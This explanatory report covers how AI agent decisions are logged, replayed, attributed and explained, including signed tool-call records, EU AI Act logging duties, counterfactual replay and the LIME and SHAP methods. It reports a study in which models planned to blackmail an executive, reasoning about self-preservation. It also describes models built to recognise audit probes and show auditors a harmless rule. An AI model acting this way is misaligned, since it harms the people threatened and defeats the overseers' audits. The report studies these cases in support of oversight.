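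Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each participant record its own part. The user's system records the request and any approvals, the agent records its actions and delegations, and outside services record what they did. A shared identifier travels with the request so that an auditor can later combine the records. In the irregular purchase, the budget system's log would show that it never answered, contradicting a false entry in the agent's log. A company could still falsify its own records, but it would have to make them agree with records it does not control. The arrangement depends on the other parties keeping records and agreeing to share them, and a supplier in a dispute with the company may have reasons not to.

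Records from two parties can agree about what happened and still leave the sequence of events uncertain. Suppose the company's file contains an approval for the 80,000-euro order, and the supplier's file contains the order. If someone wrote the approval a day late and backdated it, the two files would still match. Sharif's format has a field for whether the software wrote a record before or after the action, but the software fills in that field itself. Although the format prohibits a false entry there, nothing in the chain would expose one.

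B proposes the neater solution of making the action depend on something that did not exist before the decision. The approval system generates an unpredictable code when the manager approves, and the purchasing system will not place an order without it. If the code also appears in the record of the order, the approval must have come first, whether or not anyone's clock was accurate. The code must work only once, or a single approval could support any number of orders. It must also expire, because it proves only that the approval came first, not that it was recent. The method requires a purchasing system that refuses orders without a code. If staff can place orders some other way, the file shows nothing about those orders.

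### The time that signed records take

Institutions sometimes object that this much recording would slow their agents down. Nian and colleagues respond to this objection by testing Aegis, another of their team's tools. Aegis sits between the model's request for a tool call and the software that carries it out. It extracts the text from the request, scans it for signs of risk and compares it with the institution's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for human review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record of the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision.

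Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so twenty tool calls would add roughly a sixth of a second to a run that already lasts minutes. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a set chosen for the test and wrongly blocked six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

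The figure of 8.3 milliseconds covers the whole interception, including the network round trip and the policy check. The team did not time the signing separately, and it may take much less. The figure excludes storage and the staff time spent reviewing held calls. Still, the test is good evidence that delay is a weak excuse for having no protected record of tool calls. That evidence applies only to the parts of the trace that Aegis captures. According to its developers, Aegis records the immediate caller but only part of the chain of delegation behind that caller, and it would miss an approval given outside the software.

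### Recovering authorship when the log is missing

Logs also get lost. When someone copies an agent's output into a report or a ticketing system, the information about who wrote what is stripped out. If several agents contributed to the text, an investigator may have only the text itself to work from.

Nian and colleagues report experiments with implicit execution tracing, a technique that prepares for this situation. While an agent writes, the software slightly shifts the probabilities with which the model picks its next word, following a pattern that depends on that agent's secret key. Readers should not notice, but an auditor who holds the keys can slide a window along the finished text and score each stretch against each key. The points where the best match changes mark where one agent stopped and another began.

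The tests used groups of four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. The segments it recovered overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%. It also reconstructed the order in which agents followed one another, scoring 0.91 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match.

In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, agent-level attribution fell sharply to between 22% and 24%, though rival methods scored only 0% to 4%. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the result is hardly better than guessing if the measure is simple accuracy. The rival methods' near-zero scores suggest that the measure is stricter than that.

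At best, the technique recovers which agent wrote which text and little else. It might show that a risk-assessment agent wrote the paragraph about supplier S-17, and roughly where in the sequence it did so. It cannot show whether the budget tool responded or whether a manager had authority, and it cannot repair an altered record. It also works only if the institution embedded the signal when the agents wrote the text, which requires control over how the model chooses its words. Customers of an outside provider often lack that control. The tests covered accidental kinds of damage, such as redaction and scrambled boundaries, and leave open how the method would fare against deliberate attempts to erase the signal.

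### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets logging requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness or job applications. Public purchasing is not listed as high-risk, so the requirements probably would not apply to an agent like the one in PR-2048.

The record-keeping rule on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the systems after they go on the market, and monitoring their operation. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced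 a match, and the people who verified the result.

For a benefits system, Article 12 does not specify which fields a log must contain. It does not mention prompts, retrieved documents or the identity of the official who approved a decision, and it does not require protection against tampering. Technical standards may eventually fill in the detail, but until they do, a log could plausibly satisfy Article 12 without allowing an auditor to determine whether a particular decision followed the rules.

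Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the system's automatic logs for a period appropriate to its purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. Six months is short for reconstructing decisions, since a claimant may learn only much later that a benefit decision was wrong.

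None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late, but did not change the wording of the three articles. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to a briefing by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits, credit and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

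A private company's system already in use on those dates is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A benefits office that starts using a system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the Act requires a log.

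### An international principle and three drafts

Researchers, AI companies and government bodies who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research also set out ten principles for managing agents. One of these, auditability, is that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a run and after it. Under this principle, developers should build logs of inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Organisations that deploy agents should protect those logs and set up alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the agents' audit trails consistent.

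The principle is not binding, and logs cannot satisfy one part of it, because they record which documents an agent retrieved but not how those documents influenced the decision. The participants also concluded that regulators are converging on automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive audit trails, but that overstates what Article 12 requires.

More detailed rules may come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The proposals by Sharif, by B and by Kühlewind and Birkholz are all Internet-Drafts submitted by individuals, which anyone can do. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it, and the IETF asks people to cite it only as work in progress. Sharif's is marked as intended for the "standards track", but this reflects the author's hope and gives the draft no standing.

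*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked the IETF in May to consider a working group on the subject, and B's draft of mid-August still referred to the group as proposed. A vendor that advertises compliance with "the IETF standard for agent logs" is therefore citing a standard that does not exist. Sharif's summary of the law also needs to be read with care, because his draft of 19 August 2026 still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU duties, more than three weeks after the Omnibus postponed them, and attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12.

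### How much to keep

The most complete log is also the most intrusive. The context of a benefits decision may include medical notes, bank statements and details about relatives who never applied for anything. A complete log creates a second copy of all this, which more people may be able to read and an attacker may find.

Sharif's format prohibits raw inputs and outputs in audit records and stores digests of them instead. It also recommends replacing the name of a person who intervenes with a pseudonym or a role. For the 80,000-euro order, the record would contain a digest of the order's details and perhaps the word "manager", so it would lack both fields that the approval rule depends on. Nobody could tell from the audit trail alone whether the order complied. Sharif permits the institution to keep the raw data in a separate, access-controlled system, but only presents this as an option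 for debugging. Reconstruction requires that data, and the audit trail would still pass every check if the separate system lost it.

Digests also protect privacy less well than Sharif suggests. Nobody can recover a long document from its digest, but if a company has 300 suppliers and usually orders in round sums, someone who knows the order format can compute the digest of every likely order and see which one matches. Adding a random secret value to the order before hashing it prevents this.

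When a person has the right to have data erased, Sharif replaces the record with a marker that keeps the old record's digest, so the rest of the chain still verifies. An administrator could use the same procedure to remove an embarrassing record. An auditor would see the deletion and its stated reason, but would need evidence from elsewhere to check whether anyone had asked for it. A sensible compromise is to keep the full content encrypted, in a separate store that few people can open, for as long as someone could challenge the decision, and to require a second person to approve any earlier deletion.

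Storage cost is a weaker objection, at least for text. Suppose a run has twenty steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the context, at about four bytes per token. Saving the entire context at every step takes 1.7 megabytes. Saving each piece once, with a note of which pieces the model received at each step, takes 160 kilobytes. For 100,000 runs a year, that is roughly 170 gigabytes or 16 gigabytes, and either would fit on an ordinary laptop. Images, audio and large database extracts would cost more to store. Even the smaller version of a run exceeds the 64-kilobyte maximum recommended for a single record in Sharif's format, so the context would have to go into a separate store. Securing that store and handling requests for access and erasure will probably cost more than the storage itself.

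The institution should not rely on its model provider to keep a copy. Providers commonly delete customers' prompts and outputs after a set period, which may be only weeks, and some customers negotiate for no retention at all because their data are sensitive. These terms are good for privacy, but the provider's copy may be gone before anyone complains. The legal minimum of six months may not help either, since it applies only to logs controlled by the organisation that has the duty to keep them. The institution itself therefore has to save the context and the response at the time of each call.

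## Replay experiments that run the decision again

An investigator can run the decision again to find out whether a current supplier alert would have changed the agent's recommendation in the irregular purchase. A replay uses the recorded inputs and conditions, and a counterfactual replay changes one of them. Neither is very informative until the investigator knows how much the agent's decisions vary when the inputs and conditions stay the same.

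### Why the same input can give a different decision

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software takes the most likely token, so the same input should always produce the same text.

Running a model again on the same input often doesn't reproduce the original output, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 typically gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A model does billions of such additions for each token. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide which one the software picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

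Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes researchers at Thinking Machines, an AI company, who concluded that results vary mainly because the load on a provider's servers varies. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Engineers had commonly blamed parallel processors, which may finish their calculations in an unpredictable order. The researchers wrote software that keeps the order of the additions fixed. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a vendor's summary of the work, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs without the fix and matched every time with it, at an overhead of about 34%. A customer who uses an outside provider normally can't install such a fix, and can't tell from its own log how busy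 the server was.

How much this matters depends on whether the replay has to reproduce the model's full text or only a short decision, which is much more stable. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, at a temperature of 1.0. The model never reproduced its text in four comparisons, but that is a very small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched exactly. Pang and colleagues compared only the labels that models gave to business cases. They asked two hosted models about the same 100 cases five times each, and 93.2% of one model's answers and 98.2% of the other's agreed with the recorded label.

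An agent can reach the same decision in every replay but take different actions along the way. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes three runs in which an agent examined a record containing a negative trade price. All three ended in "quarantine", but in only one did the agent also call a tool to alert a human. An investigator who compared only the decisions would have missed this difference and called the replay a success.

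Outside data also change. In an example from *auditable*, an open-source tool for auditing agents, an agent approves a payment of $2,083.20 because the budget covers it. Six days later the budget has fallen below that amount, and a replay against the live budget rejects the payment. The rejection can help someone decide whether to reverse the payment, but it is not evidence that the original approval was wrong.

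Finally, the provider may have retired the model, in which case a customer without a copy cannot run the decision again, however good its log. A replay on the successor model shows how the successor behaves. An institution that expects disputes years later therefore has a reason to prefer a model whose weights (the numbers that define it) it can store.

### Recorded answers and fresh calls

Every replay of an agent has to handle its tool calls. Repeating them can be both misleading and dangerous, since a replay of PR-2048 that called the real purchasing system could place a second order. Pang and colleagues distinguish three ways to handle a call, and the table shows how each applies to the budget call in the irregular run.

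| Method | What the agent receives in the replay | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the recorded response | The original timeout | What does the agent do with the answer it got at the time? |
| Run a read-only copy of the tool | Whatever the copied budget data show | What would the agent do in the state of affairs that the copy holds? |
| Substitute a stand-in | A result or failure that the investigator chose | How does the agent handle that result? |

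In the tests, the three methods agreed as long as the outside data stayed the same. After a budget or a supplier's status changed, reusing the recorded response returned the old value, while querying the read-only copy returned the new one. A replay report is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the method used for each call. Reusing the recorded response is normally the right choice for reconstructing a past decision, provided the log holds the full response.

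Restoring everything else exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of 24 states in a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. To rule out variation from the model, they replaced it with a fixed script. They then restored each snapshot five times. The five restored runs always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

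The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. The copies all started from the same wrong position, so the tools failed at the same wrong moments. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, every difference disappeared. Agreement among replays is therefore weak evidence that they match the historical run, and an investigator should compare them with the original trace. The comparison has to cover the steps as well as the outcome, because the final result was the same in all 24 states even when the steps differed.

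Monperrus calls a coding agent's run execution-reproducible if its file edits replay correctly from a known starting point and its commands give exactly the recorded output. If a command gives different output, the run depended on something missing from the trace, such as an installed package or a network response.

### DNative-Twin's method and its test

DNative-Twin, Pang and colleagues' system, combines replay with the kind of record described earlier. It gathers entries from an institution's systems and links them in a graph with typed connections such as "used", "authorises" or "commits". It then copies the relevant state into an isolated environment, the twin, where the agent can run but has no authority to commit the institution to anything.

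Before the replay, the investigator fixes its conditions in what Pang and colleagues call a replay contract. The contract covers the decision and its cut-off time, the versions of evidence and policy, the people and grants of authority, the configuration of the model and tools, and the environment. The investigator records any condition that cannot be fixed as a possible source of differences. The system runs the decision under these conditions, runs it again with one condition changed, and compares the graphs from the two runs.

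Pang and colleagues separate three kinds of failure:

- A capture failure means that the graph lacks a required item. If nobody recorded the informal override, the approval has no visible source.
- A mechanism failure means that the recorded path breaks a rule, for example because the agent relied on an alert that was no longer valid.
- A divergence means that two otherwise valid paths differ between environments, as when the original run ends in approval and the replay in escalation.

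Many differences between a replay and the original decision are harmless, such as when an agent fetches the same two documents in a different order. The system classes a difference as benign if the evidence, policies, authority and type of outcome remain equivalent, as material if one of these changes, and as critical if the change breaches a mandatory requirement. If the available evidence does not support any of these classes, the system should class the difference as unresolved.

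The main experiment tested whether the system recognises unresolved cases. Pang and colleagues took 30 cases from a public log of travel permits and combined each with 11 scripted scenarios. One scenario required a request above 50,000, which none of the 30 cases met, so 300 combinations remained: 180 benign, 30 material and 90 unresolved. Recall is the share of the 90 unresolved combinations that the system identified as unresolved.

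| Evidence given to the system | Unresolved cases identified | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Graph alone | 0 of 90 | 0 |
| Graph and replay contract, including the state of the tools | 60 of 90 | 0.667 |
| Graph, contract and verification results | 90 of 90 | 1.0 |

With the graph alone, the system classed all 90 as benign. This error would have reassured a reviewer when the evidence supported no conclusion. A tool that timed out without leaving anything in the graph did not visibly change the path, so the comparison had nothing to detect.

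The experiment supports this point about missing evidence much better than it supports the system. The 300 cases are ten scenarios repeated across 30 permits, so the 90 unresolved cases probably represent only three situations. A recall of 0.667 would then mean that the replay contract settled every case in two of them and none in the third. Pang and colleagues also wrote the verification results into the test data themselves. The perfect score shows that such results help when they are available, but not how often an institution would have them. The excluded scenario was the critical one, so the experiment did not test the most serious class. The team also had to add prompts, grants of authority and replay settings, because the original permits contained none.

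In a smaller test, the system detected 36 of 42 material changes. All six misses involved raising an amount from 50,000 to 50,001. The rule changed at 50,000, but the detector only raised an alert at 55,000. A difference of one unit can determine whether a purchase needs a manager's approval, so this detector would miss orders that someone set just above the limit.

### A counterfactual replay of the irregular purchase

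Suppose the trace of the irregular run shows that the agent recommended approval before the override. An investigator wants to know whether the stale alert influenced that recommendation. The following figures are invented.

She restores the run to the moment before the agent read the alert, then replays it 40 times with the stale alert and 40 times with the current one. Everything else stays the same, including the prompt, the model, the policy and the budget tool's timeout. She lets the agent regenerate every later step, because reasoning it wrote in response to the stale alert would contaminate the runs with the current alert.

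The agent recommends approval in 36 of 40 replays with the stale alert and in 12 of 40 with the current one. The difference between the two rates is:

36/40 − 12/40 = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60

Another 80 replays would give slightly different counts. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary:

√(0.90 × 0.10/40 + 0.30 × 0.70/40) = √0.0075 ≈ 0.087

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side:

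0.60 ± 1.96 × 0.087 ≈ 0.43 to 0.77

The approximation is rough with so few runs, but zero is far outside the interval. If the replays are faithful, the stale alert makes this agent more likely to recommend approval.

This result describes many runs, but the company wants to know about one. The agent still recommended approval in 30% of replays with the current alert, so the historical run might have ended in approval with either alert. Nobody can observe that same run with the other alert.

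If the approval rates are exactly 90% with the stale alert and 30% with the current one, the chance that the stale alert made the difference in the historical run is between 67% and 78%. Suppose the random element in each run is one of 100 equally likely draws. Then 90 draws lead to approval with the stale alert and 30 with the current one. At least 20 draws must lead to approval in both cases, because 90 + 30 exceeds 100 by 20, and at most 30 can. So of the 90 draws that lead to approval with the stale alert, between 60 and 70 would not have done so with the current one, which is 67% to 78% of them.

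That may be enough for a company that wants to fix its process, but it isn't proof. More replays would narrow the interval around 0.60, but the range from 67% to 78% would remain even if the investigator knew both rates exactly, because she cannot observe how the same random draw would have turned out under both conditions. She could try rerunning with identical random numbers, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be unavailable for hosted models. Even where it is available, a different alert changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow, and there is no single correct way to apply the original random numbers to the new text.

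The experiment also covers only the agent. It cannot show whether the person behind the informal override would have acted differently, because that person's decision cannot be rerun. A null result would not rule out an influence on the agent either. If two conditions were each sufficient for the decision, changing only one of them would leave the decision the same.

### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

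The investigator of PR-2048 already suspected the alert, but in a long run with several agents, an investigator may not know where to look. Failure attribution means identifying which agent and step caused a failure. Most research on it uses a language model to read the trace and identify both.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on questions that required web searches, files and other tools. Under its counterfactual definition, an error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would have turned the failure into a success. The earliest decisive error counts as the cause.

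Three experts read the logs and judged which error was decisive, but nobody ran those corrections to test their judgments. The experts spent about 84 hours on the annotation, marked 15% to 30% of their own annotations as uncertain, and settled those cases by discussion. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with a careful human reading of the logs.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a model find the error in a log: giving it the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose the half that contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. Identifying the agent is easier because a run has far fewer agents than steps. A company that acted on even the best of these results would still blame the wrong agent almost half the time.

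Scores have risen since then, but not enough for an auditor to rely on them. In the comparisons in *DeFA* (2026), judges that read the log step by step found the right agent in 41% to 47% of Who&When cases and the exact step in 22% to 27%. They came within three steps of the error about 60% of the time. *ReCast* (2026) reports that three 2026 models using the same approach found the exact step 11% to 32% of the time on Who&When and a second benchmark.

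*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) ranked the steps of 126 Who&When runs without reading their text, using only structural features such as how active each agent was and how control passed between agents. The labelled step came first in 21.1% of runs and among the first three in 61.4%. A simple rule that favours early steps scored 15.9% and 51.6%, because 57% of the labelled errors fell in the first third of a run. The improvement over this rule could be due to chance for first place, but is more robust for the top three. Zhao cautions that the ranking measures something different from the judges' task and does not belong on the same leaderboard. Still, a judge that finds the exact step a quarter of the time may be doing little better than guessing that the error came early.

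Zhao's main proposal is a graph of which earlier results each step relied on. Zhao could not test it on Who&When because the benchmark's logs do not record what each step read or wrote. Assuming that every step relied on all earlier ones would reduce the graph to the order of the steps. Within each of six other collections of runs that had such records, the graph predicted failure no better than a scrambled version with the same number of links per step. It therefore remains unproven, though plausible, that knowing which step relied on which helps to predict failure.

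Judges do much better when researchers plant the error. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), GPT-4.1 found the planted step in 58.8% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2%. When they also had to name the agent and the type of error, they got all three right in only 25.1% and 22.8% of runs, respectively. When they missed the step, they usually chose a later one, where the consequences had become visible. For PR-2048, that would mean blaming the recommendation when the actual error was fetching a stale alert.

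Planting an error gives a more reliable label than having a person read the transcript, since the researchers know what they changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a larger successor, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 labels made by replaying a run up to some step and injecting one error there. Planted errors may still be easier to spot than natural ones. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also object to naming a cause from a transcript alone. They want anyone who blames an earlier event to rerun the agent with that event changed, or to use a method that such reruns have validated. They also want a measurement of how closely the reruns match the original, and they found no existing method that reports one.

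### Restarting from the middle of a run

Researchers can look for where a decision changed by restarting the model from successive points and comparing the outcomes, instead of asking a judge. This method is called resampling. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied it to single sentences in a chain of thought. They kept the text before a sentence, had the model write the rest again 100 times, and compared the resulting decisions with those reached when the sentence was present.

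Deleting a sentence is a poor test if the model makes the same point two lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text, and called the number of attempts its resilience. They then calculated the importance of the sentence S:

importance(S) = D_KL[outcomes when the idea never appears ‖ outcomes when S is present]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are the same.

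One replay experiment tested four models in a fictional scenario in which an AI agent can blackmail an executive. The models' reasoning included sentences about self-preservation, such as a claim that survival outweighs ethics. These ideas disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, and their importance scores were only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had higher scores. A reason can therefore appear prominently in a trace but have almost no effect on the decision.

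Some decisions result from many sentences of reasoning, with no single one responsible. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked out reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then added progressively longer pieces of this reasoning to a prompt without the hint. The wrong answer usually became more likely gradually, as slightly biased sentences accumulated. They found a similar pattern when a model screened résumés. The candidate's name, which suggested a gender and ethnicity, changed which considerations the model raised, and some of these, such as being overqualified, pushed it towards rejection. They chose résumés on which the model's answers varied, so the result does not show how common such bias is.

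The closest successor in 2026 applies the same idea to whole steps of an agent's run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the value V of a point in a run as the agent's probability of success if it continues from there. The loss at step t is:

Δ(t) = V(before step t) − V(after step t)

Suppose an agent has a 0.60 chance of success at the start of a run, 0.55 just before step 12, and 0.15 just after it. If the run fails, step 12 accounts for 0.40 of the 0.60 lost, or two thirds. Several steps can share responsibility for a failure, in proportion to how much each one lowered the chance of success.

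Shen and colleagues measured how a coding agent's chance of success changed over the course of 47 failed runs, using an average of 331 restarts per run. They then asked four leading models to read the same runs and name the first mistake. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step where the chance of success fell the most. The researchers tested 95 distinct steps that the models had blamed, and the chance of success did not fall at 64 of them. A human annotator did somewhat better, but the chance of success also did not fall at half of the tested steps that the annotator had blamed. Two of the models reported a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded.

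This is strong evidence against treating a judge's label as the cause of a failure. The judges may still have been right about what they were asked, since a step can be a mistake from which the agent usually recovers. The method compares each step with what the same agent would usually do at that point, so it is good at finding erratic failures and poor at finding consistent ones, which are often the more serious problem for an institution. If a purchasing agent always ignores a budget timeout, for example, its chance of success is already low before it does so, and the method measures no drop at that step. Only 21 of the 150 tasks in the study had the mix of successes and failures that the method needs.

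Restarting also requires extensive records. Shen and colleagues could rebuild the intermediate states of only 70 of 94 runs, although they controlled the environment and had saved every command. They could also judge each restart automatically, because coding tasks come with tests. A purchasing decision has no such test, so the company would have to decide what counts as a good outcome before it could measure where the agent went wrong. All these methods also require running the model, which outside investigators of real decisions often could not do.

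## Explanations computed afterwards from a scoring model

A model that scores people or cases is much easier to rerun than an agent. It takes a fixed list of facts, such as income, arrears and length of residence, and turns them into a number, normally the same number every time. It calls no tools, so anyone with access can safely try it on thousands of altered cases. Several methods use such trials to produce a post hoc explanation of a single score. The best known are LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations. Many researchers have proposed that institutions use these methods to meet legal duties to explain.

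### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Even a complicated model may behave simply near a single case, so LIME approximates it there with a short formula called a local surrogate.

The software makes altered copies of the case by removing some of its features at random, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of a few features to the model's outputs, and copies close to the original count for more. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME chooses the formula g that minimises

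L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model and x is the case. L adds up the squared differences between f and g over all the copies, each multiplied by the copy's closeness to x, and Ω penalises long formulas. The closeness of a copy z is

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the copy and the case. Whoever runs LIME has to choose σ, which sets how wide a neighbourhood counts.

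The method can help a developer find flaws that an accuracy figure alone would not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right 94% of the time on messages not used in training. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

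Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no short formula that fits if the model's behaviour changes sharply even close to the case. The random sampling also makes the weights uncertain, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook this uncertainty.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models under the name SHAP. The features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between this person's score and the average score. The share of feature i is

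φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and S ranges over every subset that leaves out feature i. The value v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have this person's values and the others vary. In effect, the formula adds the features in every possible order and averages how much the expected score changes when feature i is added.

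Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division has three attractive properties. The shares add up to the difference between this person's score and the average score (local accuracy), an absent feature gets a share of zero (missingness), and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination (consistency). The proof applies only after somebody has decided how the missing features should vary, and there are at least two reasonable choices, so one score can have more than one reasonable set of Shapley values. The conditional average uses only values that occur together with the known ones in real data. The marginal average draws the missing values independently of the known ones, which is easier to compute and more common, but can produce impossible combinations, such as a six-year-old with a mortgage.

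### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have led to another decision, for example that an applicant would have received the loan with an income 10,000 euros higher. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, write the strict version as a search for the smallest change v to the case x that alters the decision c:

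minimise ‖v‖ subject to c(x + v) ≠ c(x)

A narrower version allows only one feature to change. Günther and colleagues point out that, in practice, the software usually searches nearby cases and returns one with a different outcome, which may not be the nearest.

### Two warning signs, either of which is enough

Suppose a benefits office has a model that flags a claim for investigation if the claimant has recently changed bank accounts or if the address matches one on another claim. One claimant shows both signs. A flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, and her claim is compared with one that shows neither sign.

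A sign's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to the output over every order in which the signs can be introduced. Whichever of the two signs comes first, the changed account or the matching address, raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each sign therefore gets (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5.

If either the changed account or the matching address is removed, the model still flags the claim because of the other. Lawyers usually test causation by asking whether the result would have happened "but for" the suspected cause. Applied to one sign at a time, that test finds that neither sign caused the flag, although the model would not have flagged the claim if both had been absent. The same problem arises in tort cases where two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, reach it together. A counterfactual replay that changes only one condition also misses both causes. Testing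 each sign again with the other absent solves this, because the model then flags the claim only if the tested sign is present.

It is instructive to compare this rule with a stricter one that flags a claim only if both signs are present.

| Explanation of the claim with both signs | Either sign is enough | Both signs are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each sign | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME weight of each sign, when all four combinations count equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
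| LIME weight of each sign, when each removal cuts a copy's weight to a tenth | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Smallest change that lifts the flag | Remove both signs | Remove either sign |

The Shapley values are the same under both rules, even though the rules affect the claimant differently. If the office confused her address with someone else's, proving the mistake lifts the flag under the stricter rule, which requires both signs, but not under the other, which requires only one. LIME has the same defect with a wide neighbourhood. With a narrow one, it separates the rules, but when either sign is enough it gives each a weight of only 0.09, which makes it look as though neither mattered. The strict counterfactual is the most useful of the three methods here. The looser kind is less safe, because software that returns any nearby unflagged claim might report "remove both" under either rule.

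The figure of 0.5 also depends on what the office compares the claimant with, even though she and the rule stay the same. If the office compares her with a population in which each sign independently appears in one claim in ten, each Shapley value falls to 0.405. If each sign instead appears in half of all claims, each value falls to 0.125.

### Disagreement and deliberate deception

Practitioners have known for years that these methods often contradict one another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues reported that 84% of the data scientists they interviewed had met this problem in their daily work. Some disagreement is harmless, since 0.5 and 0.09 are both correct answers to slightly different questions, but it becomes a problem when someone has to act on one of them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) introduced a way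 for developers to control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. That may spare them some confusion, but explainers that agree can both be misleading, so agreement produced by training is weak evidence of faithfulness.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that an institution could deliberately make both methods give misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real person. Slack and colleagues built a model that detected such cases. It used a characteristic such as race to score real people but a harmless rule to score the artificial cases, so the explanations mostly reflected the harmless rule.

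For example, suppose the two warning signs always occur together in real claims. The model's output for a claim with only one sign then affects nobody, so the office can set it as it likes. If the model flags a claim with only a changed account and passes a claim with only a matching address, the marginal Shapley values (again compared with a claim that shows neither sign) are 1 for the account and 0 for the address. Swapping the two outputs swaps the values, but every real claimant still gets the same decision. An office whose address sign was a proxy for ethnicity would have an obvious reason to prefer the first version, because it gives the address a value of 0.

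The conditional average would resist this trick because it never uses impossible claims. But it gives credit to signs the model ignores when they merely accompany signs the model uses.

Researchers have continued to work on both attacks and defences. *SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt to foil the original attack. In their review of the field, Günther and colleagues cite findings that developers can build models whose explanations always look harmless, and that outsiders struggle to audit explanations afterwards.

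### Choosing among valid explanations

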